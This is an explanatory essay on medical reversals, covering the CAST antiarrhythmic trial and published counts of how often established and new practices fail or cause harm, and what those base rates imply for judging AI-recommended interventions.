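# Using the Record of Expert Error to Judge AI-Recommended Interventions

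## Why reversals of medical practice bear on AI advice

A medical reversal occurs when a better study than those before it finds that a practice doctors already use is no better than a prior or lesser standard of care. Researchers have identified hundreds of reversals, which give a rough measure of how often experts confidently recommend something that does not work. People now also take recommendations from AI systems, often for actions that nobody has rigorously tested, and these systems draw much of their information from the same experts and studies. The record of expert error is therefore a natural starting point for judging AI advice, though it is unclear how much of that record applies.

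### The CAST trial

One of the best-known reversals concerns drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. In the 1980s, about 8 to 15 percent of people who recovered from a heart attack died within a year, according to the National Institutes of Health record *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* on ClinicalTrials.Veeva. About half of those deaths were sudden, and doctors presumed that a disturbed heart rhythm had caused them. Many survivors had extra beats that began in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, and those with frequent extra beats were more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed that they would save lives.

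The inference has a gap, because extra beats might be only a sign of a damaged heart rather than a cause of sudden death, in which case removing them would not reduce the danger. Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack* recounts that when researchers first reviewed the accumulated trials systematically, in 1983, they found no sign that the drugs reduced deaths. Only beta-blockers, which also act on the heart in several other ways, had reduced mortality. Supporters of the newer drugs could reply that the earlier trials were small, had not selected patients with frequent extra beats, and might have used the wrong drugs or doses. A pilot study of 500 patients, completed in 1986, then showed that doctors could suppress the beats and that patients would keep taking the pills, but it was too small to show any effect on deaths.

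By then the drugs were reaching the market, flecainide in 1986 and encainide in 1987. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved them for life-threatening rhythms and for some less severe ones that caused symptoms, but doctors also used them widely to suppress benign extra heartbeats. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) reports the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other by April 1989. *Identifying Medical Reversals* (Bolder, 2019) reports that many cardiologists refused to let their patients join the trial because they were sure that flecainide saved lives.

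That trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), began enrolling patients at 27 centers in June 1987. Participants had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. In an open first phase, doctors looked for a drug that suppressed each patient's extra beats, choosing among encainide, flecainide and moricizine. They found one for 1,727 of the 2,309 recruits. Only those patients were randomized, meaning assigned by chance, to active drug or placebo, so that researchers could credit differences in outcome to the drug. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was receiving which. The design favored the drugs because it tested them only in people whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed.

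In April 1989 the trial's safety board was surprised to find in the interim data that patients on encainide or flecainide were dying at two and a half times the rate of those on placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial and published the figures in their *Preliminary report* (1989). NEJM Journal Watch (1991) summarized the final count, which showed slightly more deaths in both groups.

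| Deaths from any cause, average follow-up 10 months | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Interim analysis, 1989 | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) |
| Final analysis, 1991 | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |

In the final figures, the difference is 4.8 percentage points, or about one extra death for every 21 people who took the drugs. Moricizine stayed in the trial until August 1991, when the investigators stopped that part too because of excess deaths.

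Nobody had noticed the danger, partly because the extra deaths were too few to detect in any individual practice. A doctor with twenty such patients on the drugs would expect one or two deaths in ten months, against one or none without the drugs, and some deaths are normal after a heart attack. *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (Pratt and Moye, 1990) reports that the drug companies' own records, which covered more than 3,000 patients, gave no indication of the danger either.

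Observational comparisons also misled doctors. In Sensible Medicine's *Most Important*, the physician David Rind recalls how heart-rhythm specialists at his hospital in the late 1980s justified the related practice of trying drugs on a patient in the laboratory until one suppressed the arrhythmia. Their evidence was that patients for whom they found such a drug lived longer than those for whom they found none. Rind, then a junior doctor, asked how they knew they were not just picking out people who would have lived longer anyway. CAST's placebo group fits that suspicion. Everyone in it had responded to a drug before switching to placebo, and Pratt and Moye note that their rate of death from arrhythmia was as low as that of heart attack survivors in earlier trials who had no ventricular arrhythmia.

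The national death toll is much less certain than the trial result. *Testing Treatments* repeats an estimate that the drugs killed tens of thousands of Americans a year at their peak. *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide* (Anderson, Pratt and colleagues, 1997) compared drug sales with national death rates from coronary disease. It found no bump as sales rose and no dip after they collapsed, and concluded that the data ruled out an excess of 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year. If all 200,000 users had resembled the trial's patients, CAST's figures would imply nearly 10,000 extra deaths in ten months, so many users were probably at lower risk than those patients. A smaller toll would not show up in national statistics.

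### Reversal, replacement and net harm

In CAST, extra heartbeats were a surrogate outcome, a measurement that stands in for what patients care about, which here was staying alive. A surrogate can improve while the real outcome gets worse, as happened in an earlier trial of a similar drug, lorcainide. As *Outcome based subgroup analysis* recounts, 9 of 48 patients on lorcainide died within six weeks, against 1 of 47 on placebo. Among the patients still available for heart monitoring in the sixth week, 2 of 24 on lorcainide had severe arrhythmias, against 13 of 34 on placebo. The investigators concluded that lorcainide was an effective anti-arrhythmic drug and noted that they had not designed the study to measure survival.

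Suppressing extra beats was also an established practice, meaning one in regular use outside research at the time of the test. If a better study finds that an established practice beats a lesser standard, the finding is a reaffirmation, and if it finds that the practice does not, the finding is a reversal. The physicians Vinay Prasad, Victor Gall and Adam Cifu coined the term "medical reversal" in a 2011 research letter, *The Frequency of Medical Reversal*, which The Incidental Economist's *How much of what doctors do is wrong?* quotes at length. The letter's definition of a reversal requires a new trial that contradicts current practice and is superior to its predecessors through better design, greater statistical power or more suitable controls. Its examples include the class of drugs to which encainide and flecainide belong. For 13 of the 16 reversals they collected, the physicians listed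 confidence in the biological rationale among the reasons doctors had adopted the practice.

A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *So how often does medical consensus turn out to be wrong?* (2011) objected that the later trial might be the mistaken one. The study's team replied that the newer trials were typically larger, often larger than all their predecessors combined, or better controlled. That is a good reason to trust the newer result in most cases, but it doesn't guarantee that every newer result is right.

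Reversal differs from replacement, in which a better treatment supersedes one that works. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* (Niven, Mrklas and colleagues, 2015) illustrates replacement with two drugs that dissolve clots during a heart attack, the older alteplase and the newer tenecteplase that supplanted it. Patients who received alteplase still benefited from it, whereas the use of encainide for harmless-seeming extra heartbeats was reversed because it gave patients no benefit and some died of it. A count of expert errors should therefore include reversals but leave out replacements, because replacing good treatments with better ones is progress. After a reversal, doctors often have no new product to switch to and must go back to an older treatment or to none.

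An intervention does net harm if it leaves people worse off overall than they would have been without it. CAST revealed net harm, but not every reversal does. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) includes a more ordinary case. Doctors treating colorectal cancer that had spread to the liver used to infuse chemotherapy directly into the liver's artery because they expected more of it to reach the tumor. In a trial of 290 patients, median survival was 14.7 months with that method and 14.8 months with an ordinary drip into a vein. The method showed no survival advantage, but there was also no sign that it shortened lives. A side effect alone does not amount to net harm either, since a drug can cause nausea and still leave patients better off.

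A reversal applies to a particular use in a particular group of patients. The CAST investigators wrote that they did not know whether their result applied to other candidates for these drugs, and encainide and flecainide remained approved for immediately life-threatening rhythms after the trial. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later extended the finding to kinds of heart disease that CAST never studied. Applying a negative trial too broadly is also an error, and it can deprive patients of a treatment that would have helped them.

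### Base rates and reference classes

Deciding how much to doubt the next recommendation requires a base rate, which a single case cannot provide, however striking. A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a class of similar cases, called the reference class, before considering the details of the present case. The choice of reference class can change the base rate a great deal.

In a 2011 letter, Prasad, Gall and Cifu reported that a year of the *New England Journal of Medicine* contained 124 articles that evaluated a medical practice. Of these, 89 concerned new practices and 35 concerned established ones, and 16 of the 35 were reversals. The base rate of reversal depends on the reference class. It is 13 percent (16 of 124) among all the articles that evaluated a practice, and 46 percent (16 of 35) among those that tested an established one. *When Research Evidence is Misleading* (Huded,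 Rosno and Prasad, 2013) later gave the 46 percent figure. Both rates are correct, but neither is the share of everything doctors do that is wrong, because researchers do not pick practices to test at random.

Denominators are easy to get wrong. Retraction Watch first multiplied the 13 percent by four years of medical school, got 52 percent, and suggested that this nearly confirmed an old saying that half of what medical students learn will turn out to be wrong or out of date. A reader pointed out that the number of articles quadruples over four years along with the number of reversals, so the rate stays at 13 percent. The site published a correction the same day.

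### Kinds of AI recommendation

An AI-recommended intervention is any action an AI system advises, whether people already use it or the system newly proposed it. The appropriate reference class depends on what the system is doing. Suppose a cardiologist in 1988 could have asked an AI system about a patient with frequent extra beats after a heart attack.

The system might have repeated standard practice and advised encainide. Its advice would then be exactly as good as the practice, and the base rate for established practices would apply with little adjustment.

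The AI might instead have chosen among known options for this one patient, weighing flecainide, a beta-blocker and no drug at all in light of the test results. Such advice can fail because the options are bad or because the method of matching them to patients is unsound. The specialists in Rind's hospital used a laboratory test to match treatments to patients, with only observational evidence that this helped. A record of failed treatments provides little evidence about failed matching, so the base rate for established practices is a looser guide here. The rule for choosing needs to be tested by comparing patients whose treatment follows it with patients whose treatment does not.

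Or the system might have proposed something new, such as an untried compound or an old drug for a new purpose. There is then no established practice to reverse, so the right reference class is new interventions at their first rigorous test. A new proposal usually has a plausible mechanism and perhaps some early results on a surrogate outcome, which is about what encainide had before CAST. It lacks a history of use, although CAST suggests that years of use can reveal little.

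### The argument

The case for carrying the medical record over to AI advice runs as follows.

1. Experts have confidently adopted practices that better studies later found to be no better than a lesser standard, at a rate that researchers can measure.
2. AI advice rests largely on the same evidence that experts use.
3. Advice that rests on the same evidence fails at a similar rate, whether it comes from an expert or an AI system.
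4. So, until someone has tested an AI-recommended intervention, it calls for about as much caution as an untested recommendation from experts.

The conclusion supports caution about AI-recommended interventions, but not refusing them all. Beta-blockers reduced deaths among heart attack survivors, and a doctor who distrusted every heart rhythm drug would have withheld them too.

Premise 1 is secure as a general statement but hard to quantify. Premise 2 is plausible wherever a system draws on published research, but weaker where it has its own data. Premise 3, which applies the experts' failure rate to AI, is the most open to doubt.

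CAST can be used to argue either side of that dispute. It favors the transfer because in 1988 no adequate trial had yet reported the death rates of patients randomly assigned to encainide or placebo, and neither a human nor a machine could have made up for the missing data by reasoning better. But a careful reader could have seen that the case for the drugs was weak. The 1983 review had found no benefit, a number of trials had not shown even a favorable trend, and a junior doctor had spotted the flaw in comparing responders with non-responders. An adviser with no stake in the practice might have weighed all this and called the drugs unproven, though it could hardly have known that they more than doubled the death rate. An AI system that reliably made such judgments would fail less often than the experts did. One that picked up the profession's confidence from its textbooks would do no better,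 and if it added errors of its own, the expert record would understate the risk.

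## How often established practices fail when tested

Four studies searched leading medical journals to count how often tests of established practices ended in reversal. Their headline rates range from 13 to 54 percent, but much of that spread comes from the choice of denominator and the rules for classifying results, and the counts agree more closely than the headline rates suggest. Because researchers choose which practices to test, the rates in all four studies may not hold for untested practices.

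### The four counts

The earliest count comes from the 2011 letter by Prasad, Gall and Cifu, who went through the *New England Journal of Medicine* for 2009 and found 16 reversals in 35 tests of established practices. According to the breakdown in The Incidental Economist, 13 percent of the 124 articles on a medical practice confirmed a current practice and another 13 percent reversed one, which works out at 16 confirmations, 16 reversals and three inconclusive tests. Because the sample is small, the reversal rate in the larger pool of practices could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 62 percent, even if these tests were a random draw from it.

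Prasad and a larger team then covered ten years of the same journal, 2001 to 2010, in *A decade of reversal* (2013). They sorted conclusive tests of established practices into reversals and reaffirmations, and conclusive tests of new practices into replacements, where the practice beat the standard of care, and "back to the drawing board", where it did not. Of 1,344 articles, 363 tested an established practice. Of those tests, 146 (40 percent) were reversals and 138 (38 percent) were reaffirmations. Medical Xpress (2013) reported that the other 79 (22 percent) were inconclusive. With ten times as many tests as in 2009, the plausible range for the reversal rate narrows to between 35 and 45 percent.

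Qureshi (2017), in *Evidence Reversal*, a master's thesis at the University of Western Ontario, repeated the exercise for 2000 to 2016. About a third of the practice articles in the 2013 study were not randomized trials. Qureshi kept only randomized trials, reasoning that a reversal needs stronger evidence than the belief it overturns. From 3,560 original articles, he removed 834 that did not concern a medical practice, 964 that were not randomized trials, 1,147 that tested new practices and 4 that had no usable outcome data. Of the 611 trials left, 331 (54 percent) contradicted the established practice and 280 (46 percent) confirmed it.

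Of those 331 contradictions, 152 involved a practice that proved ineffective, 63 one that proved harmful, and 64 one that was less effective than doctors had believed or only equal to something it was supposed to beat. In the remaining 52, the practice was better than they had believed. Qureshi calls all of these evidence reversals, since each overturned a belief, but a practice that exceeds expectations is not a medical reversal. Prasad took part in the other three counts but not in Qureshi's, so it is a useful check on the coding. It is a weaker check on the rate, because its 17 years include all ten that Prasad's team had already covered.

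The largest count comes from a 2019 review by Herrera-Perez and colleagues. They read *JAMA* and the *Lancet* for 2003 to 2017 and the *New England Journal* for 2011 to 2017, starting where the earlier study had stopped. Among 7,036 original articles, they found 3,017 randomized trials of a medical practice. They identified 415 tentative reversals and dropped 19 that a systematic review had refuted, leaving 396, which they reported as 13 percent of all the randomized trials.

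### Choosing the denominator

The 13 percent is much lower than 40 or 54 percent partly because 1,373 of the 3,017 trials tested novel practices, and those trials could not have ended in a reversal whatever they found. The 396 reversals are 24 percent of the 1,644 trials that tested established practices.

| Count | Journals and years | Share of all studies of a practice | Share of tests of established practices |
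|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad, Gall and Cifu | *New England Journal*, 2009 | 16 of 124 articles (13%) | 16 of 35 (46%) |
| *A decade of reversal* | *New England Journal*, 2001–2010 | 146 of 1,344 articles (11%) | 146 of 363 (40%) |
| Qureshi | *New England Journal*, 2000–2016 | 331 of 1,762 trials (19%) | 331 of 611 (54%) |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | Three journals, 2003–2017 | 396 of 3,017 trials (13%) | 396 of 1,644 (24%) |

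The last column is the relevant one for judging whether a practice in current use would survive a test. The shares in the third column depend heavily on how many new treatments a journal publishes. Switching between the columns can even reverse the order of the studies. Herrera-Perez and colleagues described their 13 percent as slightly higher than the rate in the earlier single-journal study, which is true in the third column, but their rate among tests of established practices is much lower than the earlier study's.

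Their comparison of the three journals has a similar problem. They wrote that the percentage of trials that were reversals varied from 29 percent for the *Lancet* to 39 percent for *JAMA*, but these figures are each journal's share of the 396 reversals. *JAMA* supplied the most reversals partly because it published the most articles. The *New England Journal* had the highest rate of reversals per original article, at 8.6 percent (129 of 1,501), compared with 5.3 percent for *JAMA* and 4.3 percent for the *Lancet*.

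The same measure can be used to compare all four counts within the *New England Journal*. Reversals made up 7.5 percent of its original articles in the 2009 count and 7.1 percent in the ten-year count. Qureshi's figure is 7.8 percent, excluding the 52 practices that did better than expected. The four figures are close, considering that different people did much of the coding and the years only partly overlap. Reviewers found a reversal in roughly one of every 12 to 14 articles. They differed much more over how many of the other articles tested an established practice, and that number sets the denominator for the share of tested practices that were reversed.

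### How the coders sorted the trials

Each team first decided whether an article concerned a medical practice. The teams defined the term broadly, to include screening, diagnostic tests, drugs, procedures and changes in how a health system provides care. They excluded studies of animals or of the molecular basis of disease at this stage.

The next decision, whether the practice was established, was harder. Qureshi found that the 2013 study did not spell out its criteria. He judged from each paper's abstract, introduction and discussion, because a separate literature search for every practice would have taken too long. He acknowledged that the reviewers had no clinical experience, though they could consult practitioners, and that some trial authors exaggerated or downplayed a practice's prior use. Herrera-Perez and colleagues required documentation that guidelines recommended the practice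 or that doctors used it outside research. Off-label use and use outside the United States both counted, and the practice did not have to be widespread.

These rules produced very different proportions. Established practices were the subject of 27 percent of the articles on a practice in the ten-year count, 35 percent of Qureshi's randomized trials, and 54 percent of the trials in the 2019 review. In published comments on that review, a peer reviewer asked whether its definition of an established practice was too permissive and suggested requiring evidence of widespread use or a guideline's endorsement. Herrera-Perez and colleagues called this a fair point and replied that use of the practices on their list might range from occasional to nearly universal, and that measuring it would require searching administrative databases for every practice.

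The 2019 review counted a trial as negative if it missed its primary outcome, or if it measured something like survival or quality of life and failed to show a statistically significant advantage over a prior or lesser standard. A non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a treatment is at least nearly as good as another, counted as positive if it met its preset margin. If a trial compared two established practices, the more expensive one had to show a benefit. Mixed results counted as inconclusive. For example, the review reported that alteplase, a clot-dissolving drug, prolonged survival after a stroke without improving patients' ability to function.

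Qureshi instead asked whether the trial report presented its findings as contradicting current belief, so a third of his contradictions came from trials with a statistically significant primary result. When doctors had no settled preference between two established practices and a trial found one superior, he counted a contradiction because the trial had overturned the belief that they were equal. He noted that such a trial also supported using the superior practice.

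The teams generally had two people code each article separately and then discuss their differences, with a third person deciding if necessary. A statistic called kappa measures the coders' initial agreement. It is 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.94 for the 2009 articles. Qureshi reports an initial kappa of 69 percent for sorting new practices from existing ones, the only stage of his screening that two people did independently.

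A kappa of 69 percent suggests that the two coders initially disagreed on about 250 of the 1,762 trials, which is a large number given that the final set of established practices was only 615. If each coder labeled about 35 percent of the trials as established, they would agree on 54.5 percent by chance alone (0.35 × 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.65). The kappa means that they also achieved 69 percent of the remaining possible agreement, for a total of about 86 percent, and disagreed on the other 14 percent. They resolved these cases through discussion, but another pair of readers might have resolved many of them differently.

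### Why the rates still differ

With the right denominator, the three larger counts give 54, 40 and 24 percent. The gap between 54 and 40 is the easier one to explain. Qureshi suggests that it probably arises because he put every trial into one of two categories, whereas the 2013 study classed 22 percent of its tests as inconclusive. Recalculating without the inconclusive tests supports his explanation, since the 2013 count becomes 146 reversals in 284 tests, or 51 percent, and the 2009 count becomes 16 in 32, or 50 percent.

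Qureshi's rate is also higher because he defines reversal more broadly. Excluding the 52 practices that proved better than believed lowers it from 54 to 46 percent (279 of 611). Also excluding the 64 that were less effective than believed lowers it to 35 percent (215 of 611), but that removes too many, because some of the 64 were no better than their comparators and may belong among the reversals. A stricter definition would therefore give a rate between 35 and 46 percent, a range that includes the 40 percent Prasad's team found.

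The reason the 2019 rate is so much lower is less clear. The check against systematic reviews explains little of the difference, since restoring the 19 refuted reversals would raise the rate only from 24 to 25 percent. The handling of inconclusive trials is not an obvious explanation either, because both this review and the 2013 study include them in the denominator. Inconclusive trials might have been more common in the later review, but we can't tell from its published totals, which combine positive and inconclusive results as one figure, 1,229.

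The more likely cause is the wide definition of an established practice, which could include a drug that doctors had only begun to prescribe or used in only a few places. The denominator would then include trials of fairly new treatments, and in the *New England Journal* such treatments usually succeed. In the ten-year count, 756 of the 981 new practices (77 percent) beat the standard of care. Adding many successes and few reversals would lower the reversal rate. The two additional journals may also have contributed, since both had fewer reversals per article.

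If this explanation is right, the 40 percent figure is a better guide to practices that are part of standard care, and the 24 percent figure is better for anything that some doctors already do. An AI system might recommend either kind, and the user often will not know which.

### When "no significant difference" counts as failure

Most reversals rest on a trial that found no significant advantage for the practice. This can mean that the practice does nothing useful, or that the trial was too small to detect a benefit. A trial's power is its chance of detecting a benefit of a given size if one exists, and investigators usually aim for 80 or 90 percent. Even if every established practice worked, trials with 80 percent power would miss the benefit a fifth of the time.

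If we ignore useless practices that pass by luck, the share of tests that fail equals the share of practices that do not work plus the share that work multiplied by the chance of missing their benefit. If 40 percent of tests fail and power is 80 percent, then 25 percent of the practices are ineffective, because 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.40. With 90 percent power, the figure is 33 percent. Actual power may often have been lower. Qureshi found that 42 percent of the trials he studied either enrolled fewer patients than their own calculations required or did not report a required number.

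Some evidence suggests that missed benefits are not very common among the reversals. Herrera-Perez and colleagues looked for a systematic review covering each of their 415 tentative reversals. Where a review reached a clear verdict, it confirmed the reversal in 209 cases and refuted it in 19, so about 8 percent of these apparent failures did not hold up. However, a review counted as confirming a reversal only if it included the trial in question, so the review and the trial are not independent. For 187 of the 396 reversals that remained, there was no review or only an inconclusive one.

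A peer reviewer noted that the team had not appraised the quality of the individual trials. The team answered that it had left that to the systematic reviews, and that 147 of the 209 confirmations came from Cochrane, which is known for rigorous reviews. The team was also asked how large the reversals were, and whether they were decisive or barely tipped the combined evidence. In reply, it added information about the trials' funders but gave no effect sizes, so the list does not distinguish practices that clearly fail from those that narrowly missed significance.

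Qureshi found that the odds of a trial contradicting established practice were 2.4 times as high for trials with the lowest risk of bias as for those with the highest. The association was no longer statistically significant after he adjusted for other features of the trials. Still, nothing in his data suggests that poor trials produced most of the reversals. If they had, reversals should have been more common among the trials with the weakest methods.

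A treatment can also help some patients even when trials find no benefit on average. In *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, Haslam, Gill and colleagues (2021) describe two lung cancer drugs, erlotinib and gefitinib, that regulators approved for patients whose earlier treatment had failed. Several later trials found no survival advantage. Further research showed that the drugs worked in patients whose tumors had particular mutations in a gene called *EGFR*, so giving them to everyone was a mistake, but abandoning them would have been a mistake too.

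How a doctor should respond to a null result depends on who bears the burden of proof. A doctor who wants to know whether a practice has any effect should be slow to conclude that it has none, but one deciding whether to continue a costly or risky practice can reasonably demand positive evidence. One of the peer reviewers argued that even inconclusive trials should oblige a practice's supporters to prove it safe and effective. By that standard, the 2013 study looks worse for established medicine, because 225 of its 363 tests (62 percent) failed to show a clear benefit, including 146 reversals and 79 inconclusive results.

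### Which practices get tested

In the ten-year count, 40 percent of the tests of established practices published in one journal ended in reversal. When the count appeared, Prasad told Medical Xpress that 40 percent of current medical practice had been found to offer no benefit, a broader claim than the study supports. The team was more careful in Advisory Board (2013), saying that the reversals "at the very least, call these practices into question".

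The reversal rate among tested practices can be higher than the share of all practices that don't work, because researchers tend to test practices that somebody doubts. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 established practices don't work, and that researchers test 40 of these because of doubts about them, but only 60 of the 900 that work. Then 40 percent of the tests end in reversal, although only 10 percent of all the practices are ineffective. Nobody runs a trial of a treatment whose benefit is obvious, so the reversal rate excludes such treatments. One of the 2019 study's peer reviewers remarked that there would be no point in testing them.

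Selection can also hide failures. If enough cardiologists had kept their patients out of CAST, flecainide would not have appeared on any list of reversals. Other trials take place but never appear in a journal, and Haslam and colleagues cite an estimate that 60 percent of negative trials go unreported. Their example is olaratumab, a drug for a rare group of cancers, which received accelerated approval in 2016 after a small trial. The manufacturer withdrew it after a larger trial found no survival benefit, but their count omits it because the results had not yet appeared as a full journal article.

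Their study is the main later addition to the four counts, and it gives a much lower rate. They applied nearly the same method to three leading cancer journals for 2009 to 2018 and found 1,542 randomized trials, 495 of which tested established practices. They identified 68 potential reversals, then dropped four that systematic reviews had refuted, leaving 64. The team stressed that this was only 4 percent of all the trials and took it as a sign that evidence supports most cancer treatments in use. The 64 make up 13 percent of the tests of established practices, about half the rate in the 2019 review and a third of the rate in the 2013 study.

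The contrast with the 2013 study is the clearest sign of how strongly selection affects these rates. In the *New England Journal*, new practices proved no better than current ones in 17 percent of tests, while established practices were reversed in 40 percent. In the cancer journals, new practices failed more often than established ones. Only 68 of the 548 negative trials concerned established practices, so 480 of the 1,047 trials of new practices were negative, or 46 percent, against 14 percent for established ones. This is probably because the journals differ in which trials they attract and accept, not because new treatments do better than old ones in medicine as a whole and much worse in cancer care. A general journal with its pick of new treatments may publish mostly successes, while specialist journals also publish many new drugs that failed.

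Funding also influences which practices get tested. Industry alone paid for only 9 percent of the trials behind the 396 reversals, although it funded between 35 and 49 percent of trials on the ClinicalTrials.gov registry from 2006 to 2014. Haslam and colleagues suggest that companies prioritize testing new products. A company has little to gain from a trial that might show an existing product does not work, so such trials depend mostly on public or charitable money.

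The range of journals is also narrow. A peer reviewer asked why the 2019 review left out the *BMJ*, which has a strong record of publishing such work. The team replied that they had agreed on three journals with their funder in advance, and that reading those had already taken 7,000 person-hours and hundreds of thousands of dollars. They acknowledged that the results might not apply to other journals or fields, and that editors' decisions could have influenced which reversals appeared. Ninety-two percent of the reversals came from studies in high-income countries. A third concerned medications and a fifth procedures, but the list also includes supplements, mindfulness programs and other things people can take up without a doctor. In one trial, for example, people with access to wearable activity trackers lost less weight than people without them.

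The overall failure rate of medical practice thus remains unknown, as John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies the reliability of medical evidence, argued in a commentary that Ipaktchian (2012) describes. In the accompanying interview, he also suggested that some of the failed practices might have worked when doctors adopted them and lost their value later, as other treatments improved or the patients changed. Prasad, by contrast, told Medical Xpress in 2013 that the reversed practices had never worked. The counts cannot rule out the possibility Ioannidis raised, because a trial today cannot distinguish a practice that never worked from one that has stopped working. The distinction makes no difference to a patient about to receive the treatment, but it does affect how harshly to judge the experts who first recommended it.

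When an AI recommends an established practice, these rates are still useful if there is some reason to doubt the practice. A practice that specialists disagree about, or that rests on little more than a plausible mechanism, resembles those that researchers choose to test, so a reasonable starting estimate of its chance of failing is between a quarter and a half. Practices already backed by randomized trials fail less often. If nobody has ever seen cause to question a practice, the rates are weak evidence for or against it, since it may have gone untested because its benefit is obvious or because the profession trusts it, as it trusted flecainide in 1986.

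## How often a failed practice is harmful

Most failed practices are useless rather than dangerous, so a 40 percent reversal rate does not mean that 40 percent of tested practices hurt people. The best available estimate is that about 10 percent of the established practices that researchers test are harmful. The rate among all established practices is probably lower, but any estimate of it depends on assumptions that nobody has been able to check.

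### The 10 percent estimate

Prasad's teams counted harmful and ineffective practices together as reversals. Qureshi separated them, and his 611 trials divide as follows.

| What the trial found about the practice | Trials | Share of the 331 contradictions | Share of all 611 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffective | 152 | 46% | 25% |
| Less effective than believed, or only equal to something it was supposed to beat | 64 | 19% | 10% |
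| Harmful | 63 | 19% | 10% |
| Better than believed | 52 | 16% | 9% |
| As good as believed (confirmed) | 280 | – | 46% |

Dividing 63 by 611 gives 10.3 percent. If these trials were a random sample of similar tests, the 95 percent confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the data) would be about 8 to 13 percent.

The table also shows how often a failed practice is harmful. If we exclude the 52 practices that did better than expected, 279 failed practices remain, and 63 of them (23 percent) were harmful. If the same share of reversals in the other counts were harmful, the harm rate among tested practices would be about 9 percent in the ten-year count, 5 percent in the 2019 review and 3 percent in the cancer journals. These are rough extrapolations because the teams defined failure differently, but they suggest that a harm rate of 10 percent is toward the high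 end.

The estimate comes from one master's thesis, which covers one journal and relies on what each trial's investigators concluded about their own results. Qureshi's coding form labels the harmful category "Harm outweighs benefits", which is close to the definition of net harm. However, he did not weigh the harms and benefits himself or check each trial against a systematic review. Investigators might have called a practice harmful because more patients died or because of a complication.

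Usually only one person extracted the data from each trial, after a pilot round in which the coders compared their results. If a second reader had moved 15 of the 63 practices from "harmful" to "ineffective", the rate would have fallen to 8 percent. That change is as large as the confidence interval's margin of error, which does not account for classification errors.

### Harms in Cochrane reviews

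A second source covers far more interventions but uses a looser idea of harm. Howick, Koletsi and colleagues (2022), in *Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews are not effective*, took a random sample of 35 percent of the Cochrane reviews published between January 2008 and March 2021. They kept 1,567 interventions that the reviews had compared with a placebo, no treatment or usual care. The reviews included data on harms for 577 of these interventions, and the evidence of harm was statistically significant for 127.

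Those 127 are 8.1 percent of all 1,567 interventions and 22 percent of the 577 with harm data. The 8.1 percent is how often a review reported a significant harm, whether or not the reviewers had looked for one. Using it as the rate of harm assumes that the 990 interventions whose harms the reviews did not quantify were all harmless. The 22 percent is how often a review that reported on harms found a significant one. Applying it to every intervention assumes that the unmeasured ones are harmful just as often, although reviewers probably look hardest where they expect trouble. The two figures are easy to confuse because the study's abstract puts the 8.1 percent directly after the 577.

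Neither figure measures net harm. The team recorded only the first harm that each review listed, and did not weigh it against the intervention's benefits. A drug that causes rashes would count the same whether or not it also prevented strokes. Only 2 of the 127 significant harms concerned deaths. The method can also miss harm, because a review whose first-listed harm was not significant might have listed a worse one later.

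The data are also uneven across types of intervention. Reviews quantified harms for 53 percent of drugs (431 of 820), but for only 11 percent of behavioral and psychological interventions (28 of 247) and 7 percent of exercise programs (4 of 56). This is partly why drugs accounted for 107 of the 127 significant harms. An AI system that searches these reviews for the harms of an exercise program will usually find none, but that is only weak evidence that the program is safe.

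### Harms that trials miss or exaggerate

Many trials are too small to detect even a serious harm. Suppose a practice raises the death rate from 3 percent on usual care to 4 percent, or one extra death for every 100 people treated. A trial would need about 5,300 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Qureshi's trials had an average of 3,305 patients in total, and a trial of that size would detect it only about a third of the time. Most of his trials were probably smaller, because a few very large ones pull up the average.

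Herrera-Perez and colleagues include among their reversals a trial of vitamin A for newborn babies in Ghana. The trial had about 23,000 participants but could not settle whether the vitamin was harmful. Among babies who received it, 24.5 per 1,000 died, compared with 21.8 per 1,000 on placebo. The results were compatible with anything from 5 percent fewer deaths to 33 percent more. The trial counts as a reversal because it found no reduction in deaths, but the vitamin may have caused some deaths.

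Combining trials can reveal a harm that one trial missed. Obstetricians used to recommend immediate delivery when a woman's waters broke a few weeks early, mainly to protect the baby from infection. In a trial of more than 1,800 women, immediate delivery did not significantly reduce infections in newborns, and it led to more breathing problems. The two groups did not differ significantly on the trial's combined measure of serious illness and death. A 2017 Cochrane review pooled the evidence and found that early delivery was associated with more newborn deaths.

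The data in Howick and colleagues show a similar pattern. Cochrane reviewers rate evidence with a system called GRADE, which lowers the rating for imprecise results and other weaknesses. The higher the evidence on an intervention's harms was rated, the more often it showed a significant harm.

| Quality of the evidence on harms | Interventions | With a significant harm |
|---|---|---|
| High | 33 | 18 (55%) |
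| Moderate | 150 | 58 (39%) |
| Low | 222 | 38 (17%) |
| Very low | 156 | 13 (8%) |

We would expect this if small or weak studies often miss harm, but it doesn't prove that they do, because the best evidence may be about drugs whose side effects were already well known.

Short trials and poorly chosen outcomes can also hide harm. Qureshi's trials followed patients for a little over two years on average. The main outcome in 23 percent of them was a surrogate, as extra heartbeats were for the drugs in CAST.

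If trials detect only two thirds of the harmful practices they test, the estimate rises from 10.3 percent to about 15 percent (10.3 ÷ 0.67). Correcting for chance findings lowers it slightly. A practice with no effect will appear significantly harmful on a trial's main outcome about 2.5 percent of the time, so 200 such practices would produce about five false findings of harm.

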